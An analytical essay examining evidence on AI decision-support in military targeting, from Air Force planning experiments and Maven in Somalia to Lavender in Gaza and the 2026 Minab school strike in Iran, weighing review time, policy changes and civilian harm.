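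Some experts also refuse help they might need. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could do anything because he was convinced it would put him in danger. He may have been wrong, but he had no good way of knowing without experience of how the software performed.

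### What the Air Force timed

The US Air Force has tested planning software with military staff in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies and a team of Air Force programmers build tools in about two weeks, and staff work through simulated battles with and without the tools. Most of the published results come from Air Force officers or the Air Force's public affairs office.

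In the first experiment, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial results, in which decisions took a seventh of the time, the number of problems handled doubled and the number of valid solutions tripled, while the machines made about as many errors as people did. Because the staff used the software in their second scenario, practice may explain some of the gain. According to AFCEA, a military communications and intelligence association, participants also worked more confidently with the tools, but this doesn't show that they were right.

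The second experiment, in July 2025, was closer to targeting because the tools had to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference at 400-fold in plans per minute. But Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He told The War Zone that a plan might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. A reviewer could easily miss that, because the weapon would suit the target on a clear day.

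The eight seconds cover only the writing of the plans. If a planner needed two minutes to check each one properly, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff spent writing three of their own. Checking only the top three would bring the whole process to about six minutes, but its quality would then depend on how well the software ranked the plans. The published figures don't include the time people spent checking.

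AI tools can generate more plans than people have time to check. Henley's official account of the second experiment, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody could check some 300 solutions per problem in the three minutes available for each. Henley describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. About 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, a rate that would leave about 90 unusable options in every 300. A single correction to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 percent.

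A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of this experiment. In *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, an airman says that matching a weapon to a target took about ten minutes without AI and much less with it. The software often gave reasons for its ranking, which could help a reviewer find a mistake. The airman said it gave battle managers more confidence. The experiment's published results don't show whether battle managers became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

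In the third experiment, in autumn 2025, the tools wrote fuller plans that included supporting aircraft, fuel and routes. The best tool's plans were workable 97 percent of the time. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and only 48 percent of their plans were workable, while the software took less than a minute. The official account does not say who judged the plans, whether the judges knew which ones came from software, or how they defined "viable".

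In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put staff under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of new material, and people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted all of this material so its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

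People's 48 percent is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff performs on familiar work. The 97 percent is the result for the best of several tools, so comparing it with the human average favours the software. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which organisers added by hand as events such as airfield closures. The third experiment therefore gives little reason to think that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described from the previous one, in which the software ignored cloud.

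The results support using software for a first draft, particularly when staff face unfamiliar problems and have little time, but they don't show that the same staff could catch the remaining errors. People who produce workable plans only 48 percent of the time may not be able to recognise the 3 percent of the best tool's plans that are unworkable, especially under the stress that made their own plans worse.

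The Air Force combined several tools in a larger experiment in May 2026. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could do five or six in that time. That is roughly ten minutes per task, though he had also had a week's practice. Participants served as the expert evaluators, while the developers sat behind them and changed the tools in response to their comments. This helps developers improve software quickly, but it is a poor way to measure its quality independently. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis of the data was still under way.

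Sochia's team used the saved time to complete more tasks, and Ohlund had praised the second experiment's tools for letting commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". Neither remark proves that reviews got shorter, but the Air Force has published figures only for how many more options and tasks its staff can handle, not for how many bad recommendations they stop.

### The Army's CamoGPT pilot

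In May 2025, the US Army's 41st Field Artillery Brigade tried a language model on a related job during a five-day training cycle in Europe. The model, CamoGPT, runs on a classified network. Officers gave it the expected enemy positions, a list of priority targets, sensor coverage, ammunition forecasts and the plans of friendly ground forces. It returned targeting plans in less than five minutes. Maxwell, Roger and Davis, in *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*, compared these plans with ones human planners had written.

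The article calls the machine's plans viable but reports that it could not analyse terrain, handled badly organised information poorly and lacked the judgement to interpret what the commander wanted. It was also weak at coordinating fire with troop movements and at planning deception. An artillery plan that ignores terrain may send a launcher to a place it can't reach or fire from, so a person would have to do much of the work before the plan could be used. Maxwell commands the brigade that ran the pilot, and the article includes no scores, assessment by outside judges or figure for how long the human planners took.

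CamoGPT did better at pointing out gaps in sensor coverage, flaws in the order of strikes and points where ammunition would run short. Maxwell and colleagues think a hurried staff might miss these. A headquarters could use the software only for this, asking it for objections after planners have written their own plan. The planners would form a view before seeing the software's, as the West Point cadets did, and a mistaken objection would usually waste a few minutes.

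## Target numbers, review time and civilian harm in Somalia and Gaza

The planning experiments put no civilians at risk, so they can't show what happens to people near a target when a force starts using AI decision-support systems in a war. Somalia is one of the few places where this can be studied, because the US military brought Maven's algorithms there in December 2017 and Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, has recorded reported American strikes there since 2007.

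### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses this record to compare the two years before the algorithms arrived with the two years after. The arrival date comes from Manson's book, which places the algorithms at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the totals.

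| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The number of strikes more than doubled, and the average strike killed about a third more civilians. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 from the higher number of deaths per strike.

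The rise in strikes is much more certain than the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, and at least 31 of the 153 later ones did. If the risk had not changed, a gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in four.

A single strike can also change the comparison. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists an attack on 6 December 2017 on a vehicle carrying fighters from al-Shabaab, the Islamist group the United States is fighting there. Reports of civilian deaths range from none to five. The attack happened in the month Maven arrived, so it could belong to either period. If Shabibi counted it in the later period with five deaths, moving it to the earlier one would make the two rates almost the same, at 0.46 and 0.49 deaths per strike.

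The death counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents with fair evidence or American confirmation. Shabibi's minimum for just four of those years is 104, so it probably includes reports with weaker evidence. Airwars also had to reconstruct many of the earlier strikes. The Intercept (2020) describes how Airwars built its database from official statements, news reports, social media and documents that journalists had obtained. More people watched the air war as it grew, so researchers may have missed a larger share of the earlier deaths.

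Official figures don't help measure civilian harm in Somalia, because the US military has confirmed only five civilian deaths there since 2007. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) described civilian deaths in several strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* quotes an American official's reply that "Amnesty's conclusions are incorrect".

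### The looser rules of 2017

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump changed the rules on whom American forces could attack in Somalia by declaring parts of the country an area of active hostilities. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. For most of Barack Obama's presidency, a suspected member of al-Shabaab also had to threaten the United States. After the change, US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, could kill anyone it judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, with less coordination between military and intelligence agencies, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

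Democracy Now! asked Brian Castner, who investigated the strikes for Amnesty, how much the directive had contributed to civilian casualties. He thought it had made "a huge difference".

The yearly totals support him, at least on the number of strikes. If Maven had been the main cause of the increase, strikes should have grown fastest after it arrived, but they grew fastest in 2017, when it was present for at most the last month. The Mail & Guardian gives Amnesty's count as 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, and The Intercept puts the 2019 total at 63. By these figures, the 2017 total was two and a half times the 2016 total, and strikes then rose by about a third in each of the next two years. The Intercept counts 19 strikes in 2016 rather than 14, but 2017 still had the fastest growth.

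The totals below cover a longer period and point the same way. They come from The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia*, and the yearly rates are calculated from them.

| Presidency | Strikes in Somalia | Strikes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, eight years | 48 | 6 |
| Trump, first term | 219 | 55 |
| Biden, four years | 51 | 13 |
| Trump, less than a year and a half of second term | at least 190 | more than 125 |

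Maven was already in use when Joe Biden took office, and engineers kept improving it, yet strikes fell by more than three-quarters. They then rose to a new high in Trump's second term, at more than double the rate of his first. The number of strikes has followed the president's policy much more closely than changes in the software. Better software may have helped the military reach the second-term rate, but these totals can't show whether it did.

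Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 air operations by the United States and its coalitions in Somalia, Yemen, Iraq and Syria. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

The number of strikes alone probably did not leave staff in Somalia short of review time. Strikes took place about every 11 days before Maven and about every five days afterwards. A headquarters can check targets carefully at either rate if its commanders insist. Staff may still have hurried when a target was moving, and the number of nominations they examined and rejected is not public.

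We also don't know how much the staff used the software. Manson describes analysts working on Somalia who stopped using Maven's flickering detection boxes, so the algorithms may have played little part in many of the 153 strikes.

### What the Somali figures can support

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, and the Somali figures support this conclusion. The Intercept's headline for the article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, could lead readers to think that AI caused the rise. But the article lists other causes, including the looser rules, and says that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

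The same death rate could have come about in very different ways. If the looser rules alone would have doubled deaths per strike to 0.78, and Maven prevented a third of those deaths, the result would be 0.52, the rate in the Airwars data. The rate would also be 0.52 if either the rules or Maven raised it by a third and the other had no effect.

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The evidence from Somalia does not support that claim. A reviewer of Manson's book writes in Inside Story that the people who built Maven wanted to improve targeting mainly to save soldiers' lives, and that they don't seem to have paid much attention to civilian casualties.

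It is also unclear how well the algorithms worked in Somalia. Manson writes that the first Maven models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, because engineers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's rollout to military units, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so units may have tried the algorithms there with less supervision.

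In one well-documented mistake from this period, a 2018 drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and her young daughter, whom American staff had taken for an adult man. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes the Pentagon's investigation, which The Intercept published three years before Manson disclosed that Maven had been in Somalia. The reporters therefore had no reason to ask whether its algorithms had contributed to the mistake.

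The 64 earlier strikes include some under the old rules and some under the looser new ones. Researchers could improve the comparison, without any secret records, by starting it in April 2017. They would then be comparing about eight months without Maven to two years with it, all under the looser rules. Eight months is short, and the number of harmful strikes would be small, but the change of rules would no longer distort the result.

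A proper answer would need a list of strikes that records whether a Maven detection contributed to each one, and an independent count of the civilians harmed. Such a list may not exist. Airwars reported in March 2026 that the US military says it has no way of knowing whether particular strikes used AI. Public information about harm is also getting scarcer. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

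### The vehicle at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. They had focused most of their surveillance on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

Manson was the first to disclose Maven's part in the raid. Shabibi connects it to the testimony of a farm labourer named Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that two friends were driving him home from an olive press when helicopters attacked them. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records five to nine civilians reported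 killed in the whole raid.

If Shabibi has matched the right vehicle, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The mistake was in judging what it was doing there. Software that recognises vehicles can't tell whether the people inside are coming to fight or going home, so the commander had to decide, with American troops about 300 metres away. Without Maven, the three men might have driven past unnoticed, but the same alert could have saved American lives if the vehicle had been carrying armed men.

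At Barisha, then, software gave the commander an extra decision to make. It may also have made that decision worse, depending on how long he had, what else he could see, and whether anyone told him that a machine had found the vehicle. The unreleased review may contain some of this information.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, involved far more targets than Somalia. Much of what is publicly known about the software comes from two articles by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *"A mass assassination factory"* (2023) draws on interviews with seven anonymous current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and *"Lavender"* (2024) draws on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

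In these accounts, the Gospel processes intelligence much faster than analysts can and recommends buildings and other structures to attack. An analyst then decides whether to accept each recommendation.

Lavender recommends people as targets. According to Abraham's sources, it was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Often changing phones or sharing a messaging group with a known militant could raise someone's score. Officers chose the score above which a person counted as a suspect, and the list of suspects peaked at about 37,000 names. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man on the list entered his family's home, so that the air force could bomb him there.

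The number of names depended heavily on the cut-off score. One of Abraham's sources said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower cut-off. Lowering the cut-off immediately produces more targets, but it does so by adding people with lower scores, whose identification is the least certain.

### From 50 targets a year to 400 a day

Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until January 2023, was the former Israeli official whom the ICRC cited on the rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. He told the news site Ynet later in 2023 that a new system produced 100 targets a day during the 11-day war of May 2021, and that the military attacked half of them.

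These figures imply a 730-fold increase, but the comparison is probably misleading. Israel struck 5,000 to 6,000 targets in the 51-day Gaza war of 2014 (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh, *"The Gospel"*, Guardian, 2023). Finding that many at 50 a year would have taken at least a century. Kochavi's figure of 50 a year may include only new targets that analysts prepared in peacetime. During a war, a military has many more people looking for targets and many more enemy movements to see.

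The number of targets attacked in each war gives a better comparison. Just Security reports the Israeli military's 2023 figure for the first 27 days of the war, and the Guardian reports the military's figure for the first 35. Just Security also gives the total for just over two months.

| Period | Targets | Average a day |
|---|---|---|
| War of 2014, 51 days | 5,000 to 6,000 | about 100 to 120 |
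| First 27 days of the war from 2023 | more than 12,000 | about 440 |
| First 35 days | 15,000 | about 430 |
| Just over two months | roughly 25,000 | about 400 |

Israel was therefore striking about four times as many targets a day as in 2014. Just Security points out that the military used to run out of targets in its Gaza wars and that AI has eased this limit. But the system Kochavi described produced only 100 targets a day, so it can't account for all of the more than 400 strikes a day unless it had become much faster. The rest could have come from lists prepared before the war, Lavender, extra analysts or troops asking for air support. The public totals don't separate these sources.

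### Twenty seconds for a name

One officer told Abraham about reviewing dozens of targets a day, for about 20 seconds each. The officer mainly checked that the target was a man, since Hamas has no women in its military wing. The officer reported adding nothing except a stamp of approval.

Even so, the officer may have had time to look longer. Fifty 20-second reviews take only 17 minutes, and an eight-hour shift would have allowed more than nine minutes for each. The officer may have had other duties, but the number of targets doesn't explain reviews this short, whereas it did limit review time at the overloaded headquarters. Abraham's sources say the reviews were short because the army didn't require them to do more.

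They said that staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about the person's link to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who shared a militant's name. Checking that the target is a man would catch very few of these errors.

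Despite the number of names, a review longer than 20 seconds each was probably feasible. Spending thirty minutes on each of the 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, which a hundred officers working eight-hour shifts could complete in about 23 days. That is a large commitment in a war, and some fighters would have escaped in the meantime.

The 10 percent figure covers only errors about whether a person was linked to Hamas. It does not cover errors about whether that person was a fighter whom the law allowed Israel to attack, or whether he was at home when the bomb fell. Abraham's sources said that hours sometimes passed between the alert that a man had come home and the strike, and that in some cases the man had left and the bomb killed his family. A check just before the strike could have prevented some of those deaths. Striking sooner after the alert would have made it more likely that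 the man was still home, but his family would have been there too.

The officers who gave this testimony had direct knowledge, and several described similar practices. But they are a small, anonymous group, and people who talk to journalists may be unusually critical of what they saw. The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection rather than a result from a log of many reviews, so it may not be typical.

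### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. According to the statement, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own, stricter directives. The military also said that staff assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

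The two accounts of what Lavender does contradict each other. One describes a tool that scores people by their resemblance to known militants. The military calls it a database and denies having a tool that predicts who is a terrorist. Only documents or the software itself could show which is right.

The military's and the officers' accounts of the review process could both be accurate, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. An army's written rules can require analysts to examine each target independently while its commanders accept a 20-second look as an examination. In its statement, the military did not say how long reviews took or how many names analysts rejected.

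The military has been more open about the Gospel. In November 2023 it said on its website that a "target factory" was working around the clock and that AI helped it produce targets quickly. The stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Full agreement would be a good sign only if the analysts reached their conclusions without seeing the machine's, because otherwise it could reflect automation bias.

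### Software and orders in Gaza

Israeli commanders also changed the rules for approving strikes. Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024). They report that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier Gaza wars, officers could often strike only if they expected no civilian harm, though they could sometimes risk up to five civilians and, rarely, ten or more. The order also allowed strikes on thousands of ordinary fighters who had not been a priority before.

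Abraham's sources gave a similar number. They said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and that it had previously accepted none for militants of that rank. The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law.

The Times also found an order of 8 October that capped the total number of civilians whom strikes could endanger at 500 a day. Commanders removed the cap two days later. It was an unusual attempt to control the total harm from a day's strikes, which the proportionality test does not limit.

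The death tolls give a rough idea of how much volume and policy each mattered. A United Nations inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths in the 2014 war, or about 0.4 for each target struck. By 10 November 2023, after 35 days of war, Gaza's health ministry had reported 11,078 deaths, or 0.74 per target. Deaths rose nearly fivefold because Israel struck about two and a half to three times as many targets and deaths per target grew by 60 to 100 percent. These figures are approximate because the totals include fighters and people who died in ground combat, and because rescuers had not yet reached many bodies under the rubble.

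The looser limits could account for much of the rise in deaths per target. An officer allowed to risk killing 20 civilians can approve a strike on a crowded apartment building that earlier rules would have prohibited. Israel could have made that change without AI. The pressure on staff is also hard to attribute to the software, since one of Abraham's sources recalled commanders shouting at them to bring more targets.

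But the software and the orders also strengthened each other. Permission to bomb junior militants at home would have had less effect if analysts had needed days to find each one, and a list of 37,000 names would have been less useful under the old rules, which barred officers from attacking most of those men among their families. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* similarly argues that AI was not the sole cause of the civilian toll. It quotes Abraham's judgement that AI let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of a data-driven campaign. On that view, commanders could say that every strike had a specific target, however weak the evidence for it.

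If the army had used Lavender under the 2014 rules, staff would have had a long list of targets but could have approved few strikes. With the new rules and no Lavender, it might have bombed fewer named people but hit larger areas. Neither scenario happened, so researchers can't neatly divide the deaths between software and policy.

The evidence that a military made more decisions is stronger for Gaza than for Somalia, because the Israeli military published its own target counts. The evidence that the Israeli military made worse decisions depends mostly on the officers' testimony about short reviews, a lowered threshold and a known error rate. That testimony gives good reason to doubt that the military used the time saved by the software to check targets, since the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name apparently could have spent longer.

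The most useful records would be the system's logs, if the army kept them. They could show each person's score when an officer opened the file, how long the file stayed open, whether the officer looked at the underlying intelligence, and what the officer decided. Investigators would also need the dates when commanders changed the cut-off score and the permitted number of civilian deaths, so that they could compare periods when the software stayed the same but the rules changed.

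The rejections would be particularly useful for judging how carefully officers checked the names. If about a tenth of the names were wrong, as the sample indicated, officers who checked properly should have rejected about that many, and later intelligence should confirm that they rejected the right ones. If they approved nearly everyone, the reviews gave almost no protection.

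## The 2026 air campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran, alongside Israeli strikes. The campaign tested the Maven Smart System in a large war against a state. On the first day, American forces hit more than six times as many targets as they had struck in Somalia in the two years after Maven's algorithms arrived there.

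### How fast the strikes came

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Published counts put the total at about 2,000 after four days and about 11,000 by the end of March. Three weeks into the war, the daily number was between 300 and 500. The Intercept (2026) cites an Airwars finding that far more sites were hit in the first days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign.

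The table compares these figures with earlier campaigns. The daily averages are calculated from the totals.

| Campaign | What the military counted | Average a day |
|---|---|---|
| Iran 2026, first 24 hours | more than 1,000 targets | more than 1,000 |
| Iran 2026, next three days | about 1,000 targets | about 330 |
| Iran 2026, rest of March | about 9,000 targets | about 320 |
| Iraq 2003, 30 days | about 19,900 aim points | about 660 |
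| Islamic State, first six months | roughly 2,000 strikes | about 11 |
| Gaza 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 targets | about 430 |

After the first day, the pace of strikes in Iran fell by about two-thirds, and the average hardly changed for the next four weeks. The software was presumably as fast on the second day as on the first, so something else must have limited the pace. Commanders could gather aircraft and missiles before the war for one large strike, but after that strike crews had to return, rest and rearm between missions. In March, American forces struck fewer targets a day on average than Israel had in the opening weeks in Gaza.

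The start of the 2003 Iraq war is the closest American comparison. General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 21 March 2003 that several hundred targets would be hit in the following hours. An Air Force tally published after the invasion listed about 19,900 aim points struck in 30 days. An aim point is one spot where a weapon should land, and a large building can have several, so the number of targets was lower. Even so, staffs using spreadsheets and disconnected systems sustained a pace not obviously slower than the one in 2026.

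The two campaigns differed in ways that make a closer comparison unreliable. In 2003, about four-fifths of the aim points were for strikes supporting ground troops, who found many of the targets themselves as they advanced. Roughly a third of the bombs and missiles were unguided, so some targets needed several. Planners also had more than a year to prepare.

The campaign against Islamic State, which began in August 2014, was much slower for reasons that had little to do with software. The coalition committed few aircraft at first and had few people on the ground to find targets, and the fighters lived among civilians. Deptula recalled that some approvals in Syria took more than 45 days because of the rules. The military also counted several bombs dropped in one area as a single strike.

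CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. That would put the old limit at about 100 targets a day, but CSIS gives no source for that limit. If the opening of the 2003 Iraq war went roughly as Myers said it would, the increase was closer to two- or threefold, and some of it came from better weapons.

### Prepared targets and targets found during the war

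Many of the targets on the first day were bases, headquarters and other sites that intelligence agencies had listed years earlier. Dynamic targets, which appeared only after the fighting began, would be the better test of whether fast decisions are good, because staff had to do all the work on them at wartime speed. But the published totals do not separate dynamic targets from prepared ones.

The first day's figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly anyone can judge a new target. A headquarters could spend five years preparing files on 1,000 targets and then strike them all in one day without rushing any decision.

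Even when a target has been on file for years, staff must pick it from a much larger database, confirm that the file is still correct and assign a weapon, and they can rush these steps. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise targets. The school struck in Minab was on the prepared list, and the article's sources include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of that strike.

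### What AI did in the campaign

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Cooper said during the campaign that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but he didn't say which processes or how many targets they concerned.

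According to the Los Angeles Times, staff in past conflicts needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which included judging how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. This is the clearest public evidence that the software shortened a step involving judgement as well as clerical work. The account comes from anonymous officials, who did not say how long people then spent checking the list.

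Reporters have also written that Anthropic's Claude was used through Palantir's Maven Smart System during the war, but its exact tasks are not public. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that large language models were far from able to make targeting decisions, though the Palantir system does recommend sites to hit. In the same article, Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, warned about "short-circuiting critical human review".

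CSIS is more confident, arguing that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour or the quality of judgement, because people can check the AI's labels in the same interface. CSIS bases this argument on the software's design and offers no test of how well people check the labels. Palantir's claims need the same caution because the company sells the system. For example, it says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, which is evidence of demand but not of better decisions.

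### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, in the southern town of Minab, stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful part of Iran's armed forces. Airwars (2026) cites an Iranian description of a two-storey building with boys on the ground floor and girls above, though many news reports called it a girls' school.

The war began on a Saturday morning, while classes were under way. After the news came, the authorities announced that the school was closed, and teachers phoned parents to collect their children. Many of the parents said the missiles struck within about 30 minutes of the first notice. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at around 11:16 and another hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and the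 second missile hit that part of the school.

Early Iranian reports put the death toll at the Minab school at 168. On 9 April the Minab prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, lowered it to 156, including 73 boys and 47 girls who were pupils at the school. Airwars used dozens of sources to identify at least 157 of the dead by name. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) gave a toll of at least 175 in March. Iran's mission to the United Nations was still using 168 in November, according to Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*.

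| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October 2026 | at least 157 | 123 |
| Minab prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Iran's UN mission, November 2026 | 168 | not given separately |
| The Week, March 2026 | at least 175 | most of them |

The Airwars figure is the most reliable because it is based on names its researchers could trace to published sources. The prosecutor's figure is nearly the same. His count of children includes only pupils, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

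The missiles almost certainly hit the building the Americans had aimed at. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation, found that the school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring base were the only places hit within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March. The attackers were wrong about what the building was, as with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

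The school had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018 the walls were brightly painted and the yard had a football pitch and play markings. The school had a public website, and online maps labelled it as a school.

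### What the investigations have found

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Two sources told Reuters (2026) the same day that outdated data might have been the cause. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and investigators did not yet understand why nobody had verified it before the strike.

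The Pentagon opened a full investigation in March. Lawmakers quoted by Egypt Independent (2026) said investigators had reportedly submitted it in April. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said it had been nearly complete for months. They described a series of smaller failures: outdated intelligence, too little time, too much reliance on AI and too few people assigned to protecting civilians.

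In September, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as was another on Lamerd that spread tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes the reply of White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly, who said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

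In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report on the school strike until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would require it to hand over the report within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would not start while the Pentagon called the work unfinished.

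The findings were still secret in late November, when ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reported from the town. Relatives of the dead had begun a civil case in Tehran against the United States. The US government had not formally accepted responsibility, although Cooper, testifying to the House of Representatives in May, had linked the explosion to an American attack.

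### Whether AI was involved at Minab

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation say the Minab site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. The Guard's navy, which operates in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, was high on Central Command's list.

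The intelligence database already wrongly listed the school as a naval facility when the software made its recommendation. That recommendation was reasonable for a naval facility, but nobody had confirmed that the building was still one. No published account suggests that image-recognition software mistook the school for a barracks.

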